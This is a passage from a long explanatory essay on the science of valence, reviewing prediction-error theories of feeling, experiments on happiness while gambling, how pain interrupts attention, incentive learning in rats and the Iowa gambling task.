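In the berry example, φ is 0 when the animal sees the berry, rises to 1 with the sweet taste, stays there while the berry is in the stomach and gut, and returns to 0 when the nourishment has arrived. At the first meal, the step from seeing to tasting now gives δ = 0 + (1 − 0) + 0 − 0 = 1, and the value of seeing a berry rises to 0.5. At the last step, δ = 1 + (0 − 1) + 0 − 0 = 0, because the nourishment is exactly what the taste predicted. After four meals, the value of seeing a berry is 0.94, compared with 0.06 without the hint.

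If the berry instead contains an artificial sweetener and no nourishment, the first few meals go much as before, and the value of seeing the berry climbs to 0.88. But φ falls by 1 at the end of each meal, with no reward to offset it. The effect of this drop moves back one step at a time, so the value of seeing the berry starts to fall from the fifth meal and eventually returns to 0. Dayan simulated a choice of three flavours and found the same pattern. The sweet flavour without nourishment quickly became attractive and then lost its appeal, while the nourishing flavour without sweetness gained value slowly but ended up worth the most. He knew of no experiment that had tested exactly this.

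Related experiments do separate taste from nourishment, by letting an animal lick one liquid while a tube delivers a different one directly into its stomach. What reaches the gut strongly influences how much the animal later seeks out and consumes, as we would expect if taste gave only a first estimate of nourishment. Sucralose, a sweetener with no calories, causes as much dopamine release in the ventral striatum as sugar does, which fits the idea that a sweet taste produces a prediction error before any nourishment arrives.

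However, the guess would have to last until signals arrive from the gut, and the animal would have to remember which food it was about. When experimenters gave animals nourishing and non-nourishing pellets less than two minutes apart, the animals often confused their effects. Animals also revise their liking less than the theory might suggest. Sickness can make a food taste disgusting, but discovering that a food is nourishing increases an animal's wanting much more than its liking.

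Dayan's account is mainly about food, but it may extend to pain. He suggests that rewards may not exist in the outside world, since an animal's surroundings don't come labelled as good or bad. Evolution might instead have supplied φ for the whole body, as a rough estimate of something like how long the animal can expect to live, and changes in that estimate would serve as *r*. A burn would then hurt because the estimate had dropped. This brings Dayan close to Seymour, since a reward would be an early guess about something that matters later. But it also has a weakness of the formula, which counts only changes in φ. A burn can go on hurting for an hour while the damage, and presumably the estimate, stays the same.

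### Getting better and getting worse

Other researchers have made change the definition of valence. Their theories start from errors in predicting what the senses will detect, which need not have anything to do with reward. Joffily and Coricelli (2013), in *Emotional Valence and the Free-Energy Principle*, use a quantity called free energy, which sets an upper limit on how surprising the brain's sensory input is, given its model of the world. In simple cases, keeping free energy low amounts to keeping the gap between predicted and actual input small. They define valence as

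valence = −d*F*/d*t*,

where *F* is free energy. Someone whose prediction errors are falling feels good, and someone whose errors are rising feels bad, regardless of how large the errors are. If errors fall from 10 to 6 in one person and rise from 2 to 4 in another, the first feels better, though the world still makes less sense to her.

Joffily and Coricelli distinguish emotions by whether the change in free energy is speeding up or slowing down. A fall in free energy corresponds to hope when it is speeding up and to happiness when it is slowing down. A rise corresponds to fear when it is speeding up and to unhappiness when it is slowing down. Relief comes when free energy stops rising and starts to fall.

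They also give valence a different role in learning. In Seymour's model the animal learns from pain itself, but in theirs valence affects how quickly the animal learns from new evidence. Rising errors suggest that the world has changed and that old evidence is out of date, so a bad feeling raises the learning rate and a good feeling lowers it.

*Affective Value in the Predictive Mind* (Van de Cruys, 2017) develops a similar view and applies it to curiosity, humour and the enjoyment of art, which theories based on food and injury tend to neglect. The view would also explain why people get little pleasure from a habit, since they already predict every step and have almost no error left to reduce. It covers bodily needs too, because evolution has given animals built-in "expectations" about things like their temperature and blood sugar. Hunger is a departure from these expectations, and eating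 reduces the error.

Van de Cruys's account depends heavily on those built-in expectations. A gambler who wins against the odds has made a large prediction error, yet she is delighted. *A link between age, affect, and predictions?* points out that reward prediction errors have a sign, so they can be good or bad news, which makes them fundamentally different from errors in perception. Van de Cruys could answer that the win reduces a more important error, the gap between the gambler's wealth and the wealth she "expects" to reach. That leaves open why this error matters more than the surprise, and it is tempting to answer that she wants the money.

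A steady toothache is an even harder case. If the pain stays the same for an hour, free energy may stay the same too, and Joffily and Coricelli accept that constant free energy means neutral valence, even when surprise is high. They could reply that their theory assigns a separate valence to each level of the brain's model, so a person's general situation might be getting worse while the tooth stays the same. That is probably true of some toothaches, but a toothache can be unpleasant without getting worse in any respect, and one that fades from terrible to bad is a relief without being pleasant. A rate of change seems to describe relief and dismay well but pain poorly.

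### Asking people how they feel

Robb Rutledge and colleagues tested the role of prediction errors by asking people how happy they were, over and over, while they gambled for small sums. Their model of the answers, which *Language sentiment predicts changes in depressive symptoms* also uses, is

happiness at trial *t* = *w*₀ + *w*₁ Σ λ^(*t*−*j*) CR*ⱼ* + *w*₂ Σ λ^(*t*−*j*) EV*ⱼ* + *w*₃ Σ λ^(*t*−*j*) RPE*ⱼ*,

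where each sum runs over all the trials *j* so far. CR is the amount a person received when she chose a certain reward over a gamble. EV is the average payout of a gamble she chose, and RPE is the difference between what the gamble paid and that average. The weights *w*₁ to *w*₃ measure how much each of these affects her, and *w*₀ is her baseline happiness. The forgetting factor λ, between 0 and 1, makes older trials count for less. If it were 0.5, a win three trials ago would have an eighth of the effect of a win just now.

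*Mood as Representation of Momentum* (Eldar, Rutledge and colleagues, 2016) summarises results showing that people's happiness depended on whether they were doing better than expected, not on how much they had earned in total. A smartphone version with 18,420 players gave the same result. Activity in the ventral striatum correlated with the prediction errors and with the happiness ratings that came after them. A later study found that a drug that raises dopamine levels made people happier about certain kinds of reward, which is some evidence that dopamine affects how people feel as well as what they want.

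Rutledge, de Berker and colleagues (2016), in *The social contingency of momentary subjective well-being*, found that people's happiness depended on what a partner received as well as on their own winnings. Unequal outcomes lowered happiness on average, even for the person who came out ahead. Blain and Rutledge (2020), in *Momentary subjective well-being depends on learning and not reward*, separated the size of a prize from the chance of winning it. Someone who wins at a 30% chance has a probability prediction error of 1 − 0.3 = 0.7, whether the prize is large or small. Happiness followed this error, which people needed to learn the odds, and not the reward prediction error. This result supports a link between feeling and learning, but it fits poorly with the claim that happiness is the δ of the standard equation.

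Parr and colleagues tried to find out which quantity determines how people feel. The theories are difficult to separate because they all predict that people will feel better when they win more, but they differ on what else matters. If valence is reward, only the amount won should matter. If it is prediction error, expecting a dollar more should make a person feel worse by as much as winning a dollar more makes them feel better. If people compare their result with what they could have had, each extra dollar the rejected option would have paid should make them feel worse by that same amount. The researchers measured these effects separately and worked out which mixture of theories best reproduced the pattern.

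In the first study, 101 students chose between pairs of pictures that paid or cost them up to $5, saw what both pictures would have paid, and regularly rated how they felt. The researchers excluded poor-quality data, leaving 79 students. Prediction errors accounted for about 50% of the pattern, comparisons with the rejected option for 24%, and reward for 18%. In the second study, 191 people rated how a particular choice or result had made them feel, rather than how they felt in general. Reward now accounted for 71% of the pattern and prediction errors for only 4%. The model explained 44% of the variation in ratings after results in the first study and 86% in the second. So all the theories seem partly right, but how much each explains depends heavily on the task and the question.

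The third study, with 421 people, tested whether people learn from their feelings. Each picture now paid or cost at most 5 cents. Before each choice, a box displayed a gain or loss of $2, and half the time people received that amount instead of the picture's payout, whatever they had chosen. People felt worse about getting 5 cents when they had just missed a $2 gain than when they had just escaped a $2 loss. The amount in the box was unrelated to how good the picture was, yet people were less likely to choose a picture again if they had received its payout when the box offered more. Past feelings predicted their choices better than past payouts did. In the first two studies, payouts had been the better predictor, although the design of those studies favoured payouts.

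This is the best evidence so far that people learn from how an outcome feels as well as from what it pays. It doesn't show that the conscious feeling causes the learning. The brain might compare the payout with the box and use the result both to produce the feeling and to adjust the next choice. Parr and colleagues reply that a comparison that determines how someone feels is already part of the emotional response. That is a reasonable use of the term, but it means an emotional response could affect learning even if its conscious part had no effect. The stakes were also tiny, and the experiment didn't involve pain.

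### Why a good week makes everything look better

A mood lasts longer than the reaction to one result, and can affect how people see things that had no part in causing it. Eldar and colleagues think this is useful. An animal might have learned how much fruit to expect from each tree in a wood before heavy rain makes every tree bear more. If it learned about each tree separately, it would have to be surprised by all of them before its expectations caught up. If several good surprises in a row put it in a good mood, and the mood makes each new fruit seem better than it is, its expectations rise faster. On this account, mood represents momentum, meaning whether things in general have been getting better or worse.

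In one experiment, people played a set of slot machines, won or lost $7 on a wheel of fortune, and then played a second set with similar odds. Later they chose between machines from the two sets. Among people who had reported unstable emotions (28 in each group), those who had won on the wheel preferred the machines they played afterwards, and those who had lost preferred the earlier ones. The win seems to have made later rewards feel larger, and people learned from these inflated rewards. The result is weaker evidence about people in general, because it comes from those with the most changeable moods.

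The theory also offers a possible explanation for persistent low mood. Suppose a woman wins or loses $1 with equal chances, but learns twice as fast from wins as from losses. Her expectation *V* settles where the effects of wins and losses balance, so 2(1 − *V*) = 1 + *V*, and *V* is one third. She expects to gain about 33 cents each time but on average gains nothing. Her excessive optimism therefore keeps her unhappy, because she is disappointed by an average of about 33 cents a time for as long as she plays. Eldar and colleagues suggest that something like this may contribute to depression.

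### Learning as a sign of consciousness

In their 2019 book *The Evolution of the Sensitive Soul*, the biologists Simona Ginsburg and Eva Jablonka argue that an animal is conscious if it is capable of what they call unlimited associative learning. Simple conditioning isn't enough, because people can learn some associations without being aware of them. An animal capable of unlimited associative learning can learn about a new combination of features, such as a certain colour with a certain smell, as well as about each feature alone. It can connect a cue with an outcome that comes after a gap. It can also build one association on another, so that if a light predicts food and a sound predicts the light, the sound becomes attractive too. And it can change its response to a cue when the outcome gains or loses value, as when a food it used to like has made it ill. The learning is "unlimited" because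 there is no practical end to the combinations and chains the animal could learn.

Ginsburg and Jablonka start from abilities that many researchers associate with even the simplest consciousness, including binding separate features into one object, making information available across the brain, attending selectively, holding information over time, assigning values flexibly, and distinguishing one's own body from the world. They argue that an animal needs all of these working together to learn in this open-ended way. Such learning is therefore a marker of consciousness. An animal that has it is very probably conscious, although one that lacks it might be too.

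Valence fits this account because an animal that can revise the value of anything it meets needs some general way of registering good and bad. Lacalli (2024), in *The function(s) of consciousness*, also gives learning a major role, and adds that the animal must be able to store and recall its experiences, since conditioning without memory would not let it change its own actions.

But even if every animal that learns in this way has feelings, that wouldn't explain what the feelings do. They might do some of the learning or only accompany the machinery that does it. Lacalli holds that explaining why consciousness evolved requires finding something it does better than every unconscious alternative, which he considers a daunting and perhaps impossible task at present. Markers can also fail outside the group of animals that suggested them. Biologists use the mirror test, in which an animal notices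 a spot of dye on its own face, as evidence of self-awareness, but Tomasik points out that a programmer could train a robot to pass it by detecting the dye and touching the spot.

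## Why does pain take over attention?

An animal that gets hurt is usually busy with something else, such as feeding or watching a rival. Pain may teach it to be more careful next time, but the animal also has to deal with its current injury, and it can't do that while its attention is still on the food or the rival.

### Needs that can't wait their turn

In *Motivational and Emotional Controls of Cognition*, the economist and psychologist Herbert Simon (1967) explained why a mind with limited attention needs interruptions. He assumed that the brain can do only a few attention-demanding things at a time, and that it organises them under goals. Someone walking to the 1400 block of a street repeats two steps, walking a block and crossing an intersection, until she arrives. If she gets hungry on the way, her brain puts lunch in a queue of goals to pursue later. The queue keeps her behaviour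 coherent, and it works for any need that arises well before it must be met.

Suppose an animal can survive three days without water and takes up to half a day to find some. It can put off looking for water for two and a half days at most, and then it has to start, whatever else it is doing. A falling branch, by contrast, comes without warning. Simon concluded that some process must monitor for urgent needs and dangers almost continuously while the rest of the system pursues its current goal, and must be able to interrupt that pursuit. He identified emotion with this interruption mechanism.

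In *Pain Demands Attention*, Eccleston and Crombez (1999) make a similar argument about pain. They give the example of a party guest who burns her tongue on some food while a friend is telling her an interesting story. She breathes in sharply, loses track of the story, and focuses on getting rid of the heat. But she still wants to hear the story, so her attention switches between her friend and her mouth until the burning fades. Eccleston and Crombez think that attention selects what to do as well as what to perceive, and that the brain selects pain in order to escape its cause.

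Pain interrupts attention more when it is intense, new, unpredictable or threatening. In one experiment, students had to tell tones apart while receiving mild electric shocks. The shocks disrupted performance more in the half who had been told that a very painful shock might come at any moment. Pain is also hard to get used to. In an experiment from the 1960s, people's skin stopped reacting to painful heat only after repeated exposure over as many as 100 days, and the reaction came back as soon as they experienced unrelated stress.

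Two groups of researchers put people's hands in painfully cold water and found that hard mental tasks reduced the pain no more than easy ones, even though hard tasks use more attention. How much the person cares about the task may matter more. *Distraction from pain depends on task demands and motivation* describes an experiment in which people did a memory task during painful heat. Their performance tended to fall unless they could earn a reward.

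Simon noticed that an interruption system can also prevent the response it is meant to prompt, because a persistent stimulus may keep interrupting that response. Eccleston and Crombez describe chronic pain as "chronic interruption", in which pain keeps causing an urge to escape although there is nothing the person can escape from.

### Tones, letters and a hot plate

Crombez, Eccleston and colleagues (1996), in *The disruptive nature of pain*, had healthy volunteers judge whether tones were high or low. During the task, the volunteers either received a painful electric shock or saw a neutral picture of a face. Some tones came a tenth of a second after the shock or picture began, some 1.5 seconds after it began, and others a second after it ended. The shock disrupted performance most when the tone came right after the shock began. When the tone came 1.5 seconds after the start, the researchers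 found no difference between the shock and the picture.

One would expect an alarm to work this way, with most of its effect at the start. But a shock differs from a picture in many ways besides being painful. Moore, Keogh and Eccleston (2012), in *The interruptive effect of pain on attention*, therefore compared painful heat with both harmless warmth and no heat. Pain impaired performance on three of seven tasks. In one, people watched a stream of letters and said whether each letter matched an earlier one. The other two required them to switch between rules or to do two things at once. Pain had no detectable effect on the remaining four tasks, which included watching for a target over a long period.

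The same researchers then returned to the three sensitive tasks. Moore, Keogh and Eccleston (2013), in *The effect of threat on attentional interruption by pain*, tested 50 adults with a hot plate on the ankle, set to vary around each person's pain threshold. Moore, Eccleston and Keogh (2017), in *Cognitive load selectively influences the interruptive effect of pain on attention*, tested 63 adults, about 20 on each task, and gave everyone easier and harder versions. The results under pain were:

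| Task | 2012 | 2013 | 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching letters | Worse | 22.3 of 30 matches found, compared with 24.0 without pain | No clear effect on the easier version; 18.9 of 30 on the harder one, compared with 21.0 |
| Switching rules | Worse | Switching lowered accuracy by 3.7 percentage points, compared with 2.0 without pain | No clear effect |
| Two tasks at once | Worse | No clear effect | No clear effect |

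Letter matching was the only task that pain impaired every time, and even that result was inconsistent. In 2013, pain impaired the version in which people matched each letter with the one two places back, which was the easier version in 2017. Moore and colleagues suggest that the effects may be small and unreliable. With about 20 people per task, they could also have missed a real effect. But in *The effect of pain on task switching*, Attridge, Keogh and Eccleston found that pain made people slower and less accurate on several switching tasks.

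The 2013 experiment also failed to confirm that threat makes pain more disruptive. The researchers told half the participants that their skin was only just resistant enough for them to take part safely. This warning made no difference to the effect of pain, but the participants who received it were no more anxious than the others, so the experiment was a weak test of the idea.

Gong, Fan and Luo combined the results of eight studies in *Does experimentally induced pain affect attention?* (2019) and also found small effects. Pain slowed people by about 9 milliseconds when they had to stay alert for a target, although Moore's group had found no effect on that kind of task in 2012. When a cue drew attention to one place, people in pain responded about 7 milliseconds faster to targets there and 7 milliseconds slower to targets elsewhere, but both differences could be due to chance. Gong and colleagues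 found no effect on tasks that involve resolving conflicts or holding back a response, but this estimate came from only two studies and was too imprecise to rule out a change of 60 milliseconds in either direction. They judged all eight studies to have a high risk of bias.

These experiments support the claim that pain competes for attention, but the pain in them did not take attention over. A person who finds 7% fewer matching letters is still mostly attending to the letters. This is partly because ethics limits the kind of pain researchers can cause. The participants knew that the heat was safe and would soon stop, and they could leave. If Eccleston and Crombez are right about threat, pain without those reassurances should interrupt more.

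### Choosing while in pain

Pain might also affect what people choose, by making them care more about the next few minutes than about next week. Koppel, Andersson and colleagues (2017), in *The effect of acute pain on risky and intertemporal choice*, heated the forearms of 107 people for a minute at a time while they made choices about real money. In one task, they could have a smaller sum that day or the next, or a larger sum one or five days later. They chose the earlier payment more often when in pain. When they stood to gain money, they also took the risky option more often in pain (68% of the time) than without it (63%). Pain made no such difference when they stood to lose money.

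Koppel and colleagues suggest that people in pain want something soon to make up for it. This is a reasonable guess, but none of the choices offered relief from the pain, and even the earliest payment came after the heat had stopped. The experiment shows that pain can make people less patient about money, but it is weaker evidence that they overvalue relief. Someone who gives up a lot to end severe pain may be right about how bad it is.

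Simon Brown has doubts about a common currency, partly because pain captures attention. If pain draws an animal's attention away from its other needs, the animal will find it harder to weigh those needs against the injury. A hungry deer with a badly cut leg might stop looking for food because it can attend to little except the leg, even if it would do better to keep looking.

The disagreement is partly about how intense the pain is. A walker with a mild ache can weigh it against the view from the top of the hill, but someone whose sleeve is on fire doesn't weigh the pain against anything. Capturing attention is also a separate step from deciding what to do. When the party guest burns her tongue, the pain takes her attention from the story, and she can then compare the relief of spitting out the food with the embarrassment of doing it in front of her friend. The interruption helps because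 it makes her consider the burn. It would distort her decision only if the pain made her forget about her friend.

In Cabanac's experiment, people endured the pain of sitting against a wall for longer when they were paid more. This suggests that people can still weigh fairly strong pain against a reward. If pain had taken over at a certain intensity, extra money should have stopped making a difference at that point. However, these people had agreed to the pain and could end it by standing up, unlike most injured animals.

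### Pain that comes later

People with serious injuries sometimes feel no pain until they reach safety. The neurologist Howard Fields proposed the motivation-decision model to explain this. In this model, the brain compares the importance of responding to an injury with that of the other things it could do, and it can do this unconsciously. If something else matters more, such as escaping a predator, a pathway from the midbrain through the brainstem to the spinal cord weakens the nociceptive signals on their way to the brain. This pathway depends partly on opioids that the body makes. If the injury matters more, the pathway can strengthen the signals instead.

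As the model predicts, rats became less sensitive to pain when they faced a predator or a rival in experiments cited by Eccleston and Crombez. The best-known human evidence is harder to interpret. In 1956 the anaesthetist Henry Beecher described soldiers with extensive wounds who complained little of pain and seldom asked for pain relief. He thought this was because a wound meant they had escaped from the battle alive. But he questioned them in hospital, and if danger only delays pain, theirs should have started by then. Knowing they had escaped may have reduced their pain, but that would not show that an emergency suppresses it.

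The effect of danger also seems to depend on what the danger is. The students who expected a severe shock were more disrupted by mild ones, while the rats facing a predator felt less pain. For the rats, dealing with the predator was more urgent than attending to a wound. The students feared the shocks themselves, so it made sense for them to notice every one.

If Fields is right, the brain can compare an injury with other needs before the person feels any pain. That comparison can't depend on how bad the pain feels, which is a problem for Cabanac's view that choices depend on a sum of pleasure and displeasure. Even if Cabanac said that the person's fear outweighs the pain, the pain should still hurt, just as the cold still felt unpleasant to walkers who chose to put up with it.

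### Would an alarm have to feel bad?

Pleasant things can also interrupt attention. Eccleston and Crombez quote William James's example of a lover's tap on the window, which is faint but hard to miss. They also cite a 1996 study by Bradley and colleagues, in which highly arousing stimuli interfered with task performance whether they were pleasant or unpleasant. *Tonic pain reduces autonomic responses and EEG functional connectivity*, a 2022 paper, describes a theory in which one motivational system directs attention to threats and another to things like food.

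Pleasure probably needs to interrupt less often than pain does. An animal that overlooks a berry can usually find another, but it may die if it overlooks a snake bite. Pleasure is also useful when it keeps an animal doing what it is already doing, such as eating, which requires no interruption.

Bradley's result casts doubt on whether pain interrupts because it is unpleasant. If pleasant and unpleasant things both capture attention when they are arousing enough, the arousal may be responsible, and valence may only affect whether the animal then approaches or retreats. *Phasic and Tonic Pain Differentially Impact the Interruptive Function of Pain* also cites evidence that the disruption caused by pain does not depend only on how aversive it is. Some other feature of pain must then cause part of the disruption, though unpleasantness could still cause the rest.

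How pain feels does seem to be related to how much it disrupts attention. *Inter-individual predictors of pain inhibition during performance of a competing cognitive task* reports an experiment in which 41 adults did a letter-matching task during painful heat and rated the intensity of the pain on each trial. The ratings statistically accounted for the effect of the heat on their performance. But intensity is not the same as unpleasantness, and the brain activity that made the pain feel intense might also have disrupted the task directly.

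Simon deliberately left feelings out of his theory. He assumed that they come from the body's arousal, such as a racing heart, which follows the interruption. If so, they come too late to cause it. He also pointed to EPAM, a computer program that already had a simple interruption system. EPAM modelled how people memorise lists of syllables from a rotating drum, and it could break off from learning one syllable when the next appeared. Simon explained how it did this without referring to feelings.

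Unpleasantness might instead help hold attention after the interruption. People can easily ignore an alarm a moment after noticing it, but a bad feeling is harder to dismiss. Carruthers thinks this is how fear keeps a hiker's attention on a bear. The patients with significant pain a year after a cingulotomy dwelt on it less, which fits this suggestion if the operation made their pain less unpleasant. The tone experiment doesn't support it, since the disruption disappeared after 1.5 seconds of pain. However, the shocks were brief and harmless, so the volunteers had little reason to keep attending to them. A programmer could also make a machine return to an alarm every few seconds until someone dealt with the cause, so holding attention doesn't obviously require a bad feeling either.

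## How do feelings steer plans about the future?

People often plan around feelings they aren't having. Someone who is comfortable now books a dentist's appointment because she expects her tooth to hurt later, and she can shop for dinner when she's full from lunch. To plan like this, her brain has to estimate how good or bad each outcome would be. Feelings could help in two ways. The brain may have stored a value based on past feelings, or imagining the outcome may produce a feeling now.

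### Habits and goals

Some behaviour that looks planned is only habit, a response that a familiar situation triggers because it worked there before. After moving the kitchen bin, people may go on dropping teabags where it used to stand. A goal-directed action depends on what someone expects it to lead to and how much they value that outcome now. Burton and Balleine (2022) explain in *The positive valence system, adaptive behaviour and the origins of reward* that a reward strengthens a habit by "stamping in" the link between a situation and a movement. A rat that presses a lever out of habit therefore needn't expect any particular food.

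Psychologists separate the two by changing what the outcome is worth. *Animal emotion*, a 2018 review, describes an experiment in which Colwill and Rescorla taught rats to press a lever for one food and pull a chain for another. They then put the rats off one of the foods by following it with injections of lithium chloride, which makes rats ill. When the rats next had the lever and chain, they cut down mainly on the action that had earned the food they now disliked. Researchers deliver no food during such a test, so the rats have to combine what they know about the action with what they know about the food. If food were delivered, *Translational studies of goal-directed action* explains, the rats could learn during the test that the action now leads to something unpleasant.

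### Rats that had to taste it again

Bernard Balleine and Anthony Dickinson suspected that falling ill isn't enough to change what a food is worth to an animal making a plan. *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain* (Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson, 2005) summarises the experiment that Balleine and Dickinson published in 1991. Thirsty rats pressed a lever for sugar water in a single session. Some were injected with lithium chloride immediately afterwards, while others were injected too late to connect the illness with the drink. Some rats from each group then tasted the sugar water again, while the others got plain water. Finally, all the rats could press the lever again, but it no longer delivered anything.

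Of the rats that fell ill straight after drinking the sugar water, only those that had tasted it again pressed less. The others kept pressing for a drink they would have found disgusting. If the sugar water had simply become a warning of illness, all of them should have pressed less.

In 1992, Balleine found a similar result for hunger after training well-fed rats to press a lever for unfamiliar foods and then depriving some of them of food. The hungry rats pressed no more than the well-fed ones unless they had already eaten the food while hungry. Burton and Balleine report the same pattern for thirst, warmth and sex. Dickinson and Balleine call it incentive learning when an animal learns what an outcome is worth by experiencing it in its current condition.

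In the early 1990s, by contrast, Rescorla found that rats worked less for a food after a single illness, even before tasting it again. Balleine and colleagues think the results differed because the action was closer to the food in Rescorla's experiments. In the 1991 experiment, a rat had to press the lever and then push open a panel to reach the drink, and illness reduced the panel pushing at once. Rescorla's apparatus had no panel, so pressing the lever or pulling the chain was the last step before the food.

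To test this, Balleine and colleagues trained 16 rats to perform two actions in order, such as pulling a chain and then pressing a lever, for sugar water. Half had the injection immediately afterwards and half six hours later. The next day, the rats injected immediately did less of the second action but just as much of the first. In a second experiment, all 16 rats had the injection immediately, and those that then tasted the sugar water again did less of the first action too. Similarly, a person might order the curry that made her ill last month, then lose her appetite when it arrives.

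Balleine and colleagues suggest that cues near the food affect behaviour directly, while more distant actions depend on the value the animal has learned through tasting. They also consider a simpler explanation of the results that gives feelings no special role. Illness may first spoil only the most noticeable features of the sugar water, which the rat associates mainly with the last action, and tasting may then spoil the less noticeable features too. But damage to one part of the nucleus accumbens stops cues from boosting the rat's actions, while damage to another part stops the rat from adjusting to a change in the food's value. This supports their view that two processes are at work.

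### The hedonic interface

Dickinson and Balleine inferred that feelings link the brain systems that register hunger, thirst and sickness to the system that works out which action leads to which outcome, and that there is no direct connection between them. A rat finds out what sugar water is now worth by drinking it and feeling pleasure or disgust, and it can then use this value in planning. *Animal emotion* calls this Hedonic Interface Theory and notes that Dickinson and Balleine meant it as a theory of conscious feeling. Campero quotes Patrick Butlin's stronger claim that bodily states can influence goal-directed choices only through conscious pleasure and displeasure, and his suggestion that the function of consciousness in general is to provide this kind of interface.

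Dickinson and Balleine saw an advantage in keeping planning separate from hunger. In a 1994 passage quoted in *An Interface Problem*, a set of philosophy lecture slides, they wrote that incentive learning leaves goal-directed actions "liberated from the tyranny of primary motivation". A shopper who has just had lunch can still buy food for the week, because she doesn't have to be hungry to know that she will want it.

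The gap doesn't affect all behaviour. Steven Byrnes's *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment* contrasts incentive learning with a study by Mike Robinson and Kent Berridge. They taught well-nourished rats that when a lever appeared, they would get a squirt of intensely salty water in the mouth, and the rats learned to avoid the lever. The researchers then made the rats short of salt for the first time in their lives. When the lever next appeared, the rats went straight to it and nibbled it, even though they hadn't yet tasted salt in their new condition. The brain can therefore work out that an outcome has become valuable without experiencing it again, at least when the animal is reacting to a cue rather than working for a goal.

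The main objection to the hedonic interface is that tasting may only update a stored value. Suppose a rat's brain has given sugar water a value of 0.8. Illness changes how the brain will react to the taste, but the stored value stays at 0.8, so the rat keeps pressing. When it next drinks, the reaction is strongly negative, the value falls to −0.5, and the rat stops. This explains the 1991 results whether or not the rat feels the reaction. Supporters of the interface can reply that in people the reaction is normally a feeling, such as disgust. But tasting would produce both the feeling and any unfelt reaction, so the experiment doesn't show which of them changed the value.

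Incentive learning is therefore good evidence for functional valence, but it is evidence for felt valence only if we assume that rats' reactions resemble ours. According to *Animal emotion*, nobody had successfully repeated these experiments in any animal except rats by 2018.

### Trying out a future in imagination

A stored value is little help with an outcome that someone has never experienced. According to Carruthers, people can instead imagine each option and respond to it with a feeling. If no option conflicts with their existing goals, they generally choose the one that feels best overall. For example, a father deciding whether to take his toddler camping for the first time can picture the family in a wet tent at five in the morning and notice his heart sink. Carruthers thinks some birds may do something similar, since they can plan several steps ahead.

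The rats' behaviour makes it hard to extend this account to all planning. If imagining the sugar water had disgusted the sick rats, they wouldn't have needed to taste it again. Perhaps a rat pressing a lever doesn't imagine the drink at all, or imagines it as it tasted last time. In the second case, the rat would be relying on an out-of-date value, and people may sometimes do the same when they imagine things.

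On Carruthers's evaluativist view, people can choose by how imagined outcomes feel without planning only for the sake of their own feelings, because a good feeling represents the imagined outcome as good. A mother writing a will, for example, feels good when she imagines her children living securely after her death. The feeling guides her plan, but the plan's goal is their security, which she won't be there to enjoy. Carruthers thinks that if valence is instead a command about experience ("more of me!") and every decision depends on valence, then people do plan only for the sake of their own feelings.

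Some plans aim at feelings. Moncoucy and colleagues give bungee jumping and ultramarathons as examples, and argue that feelings that evolved as rough signs of fitness became worth having for their own sake. Someone who books a bungee jump wants the thrill, and would presumably be disappointed without it.

Carruthers thinks valence can be unconscious. It can attach to an unconscious state and help make that state conscious. His account of planning is therefore mainly about what valence does, even though its clearest examples, like the father's sinking heart, are feelings.

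### Four decks of cards

The neurologist Antonio Damasio proposed that the body takes part in this kind of evaluation. *Unconscious knowledge* describes his somatic marker hypothesis as the scientific version of "gut feeling". According to the hypothesis, the ventromedial prefrontal cortex learns to associate situations with the bodily changes that came with them, so a similar situation later triggers the same emotional response. Often the brain only simulates the bodily change, a process Damasio calls the "as-if body loop".

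Antoine Bechara, Damasio and their colleagues at the University of Iowa tested the idea with a card game, now known as the Iowa gambling task. Players draw 100 cards from four decks without knowing what each deck pays. Every card wins money, but some also carry a loss. *Is deck C an advantageous deck in the Iowa Gambling Task?* lists the payoffs card by card, and over ten cards they come to:

| Deck | Winnings | Losses | Overall |
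|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A | $1,000 | $1,250, over five cards | −$250 |
| B | $1,000 | $1,250, on one card | −$250 |
| C | $500 | $250, over five cards | +$250 |
| D | $500 | $250, on one card | +$250 |

Someone who drew only from decks A and B would lose about $2,500 over the game, while someone who kept to C and D would win about as much. Healthy players gradually moved to C and D. Patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex preferred A and B throughout.

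The Iowa group also measured how much players sweated and asked them what they knew about the decks. *Decomposing decision-making in preschoolers* recounts that healthy players went through a stage when they said they didn't know which decks were best but already sweated more before drawing from the bad ones. They began to report hunches after around 50 cards, according to *Working Memory in the Processing of the Iowa Gambling Task*. This seemed to show that bodily reactions guided people's choices before they could explain them.

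That conclusion depends on how well the researchers had measured what players knew. *Emotion-based learning* reports that the Iowa group asked only two broad questions: what was going on in the game, and how the player felt about it. A player might know that deck C was better than deck A and still say she had no idea what was going on. In 2004, Tiago Maia and James McClelland asked more detailed questions about each deck. They found that players who chose well could usually say which decks were better, often early in the game. They argued that the task therefore gave no good reason to think that unconscious bodily signals guided the choices.

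Fernie and Tunney (2013), in *Learning on the IGT follows emergence of knowledge*, examined whether knowledge or changes in sweating came before better play on the Iowa Gambling Task (IGT). They questioned players after every ten cards and recorded their sweating throughout. Players improved after they had gained useful knowledge, but their improvement did not follow a difference in sweating between good and bad decks.

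Sweating is also a poor measure of valence because it rises with excitement as well as dread, and decks A and B offer bigger wins as well as bigger losses. The patients' choices are hard to interpret too. Decks A and B look better at first, since deck A has no loss until the third card and deck B has none until the ninth. A patient who had trouble giving up a choice that used to pay would do badly even if her feelings were normal.

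Damasio's idea that people evaluate options partly through emotion could still be right, but this task is weak evidence for it. Even if the Iowa group had been right that a bodily response guides people before they notice anything, that response would be a control signal, and the options might start to feel good or bad only when people had hunches about them.

### Where people stop looking ahead

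Planning several steps ahead is also hard because the number of possible sequences grows very quickly. With two options at each step, there are 4 sequences of two steps and 256 of eight. Someone planning eight steps ahead has to ignore most of those sequences, and how bad an early step looks could help her decide which ones.

Huys, Eshel and colleagues (2012), in *Bonsai Trees in Your Head*, tested this on 46 healthy volunteers, who pressed one of two keys to move between six boxes on a screen. Each move won or lost a known amount, and the volunteers had to plan two to eight moves to earn as much as possible. Some moves carried a large loss of 140, 100 or 70, depending on the volunteer's group. The largest win was 140 for everyone, and volunteers sometimes had to accept the large loss to reach it.

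The researchers suspected that people would stop exploring a sequence as soon as it reached a large loss, which they called pruning the decision tree. The following two-move tree is invented, but uses amounts like theirs. Going left brings the large loss, and going right brings a loss of 20. The player then chooses again:

| Sequence | Total if the large loss is 140 | Total if it is 70 |
|---|---:|---:|
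| Left, then win 140 | 0 | +70 |
| Left, then lose 20 | −160 | −90 |
| Right, then win 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Right, then lose 20 | −40 | −40 |

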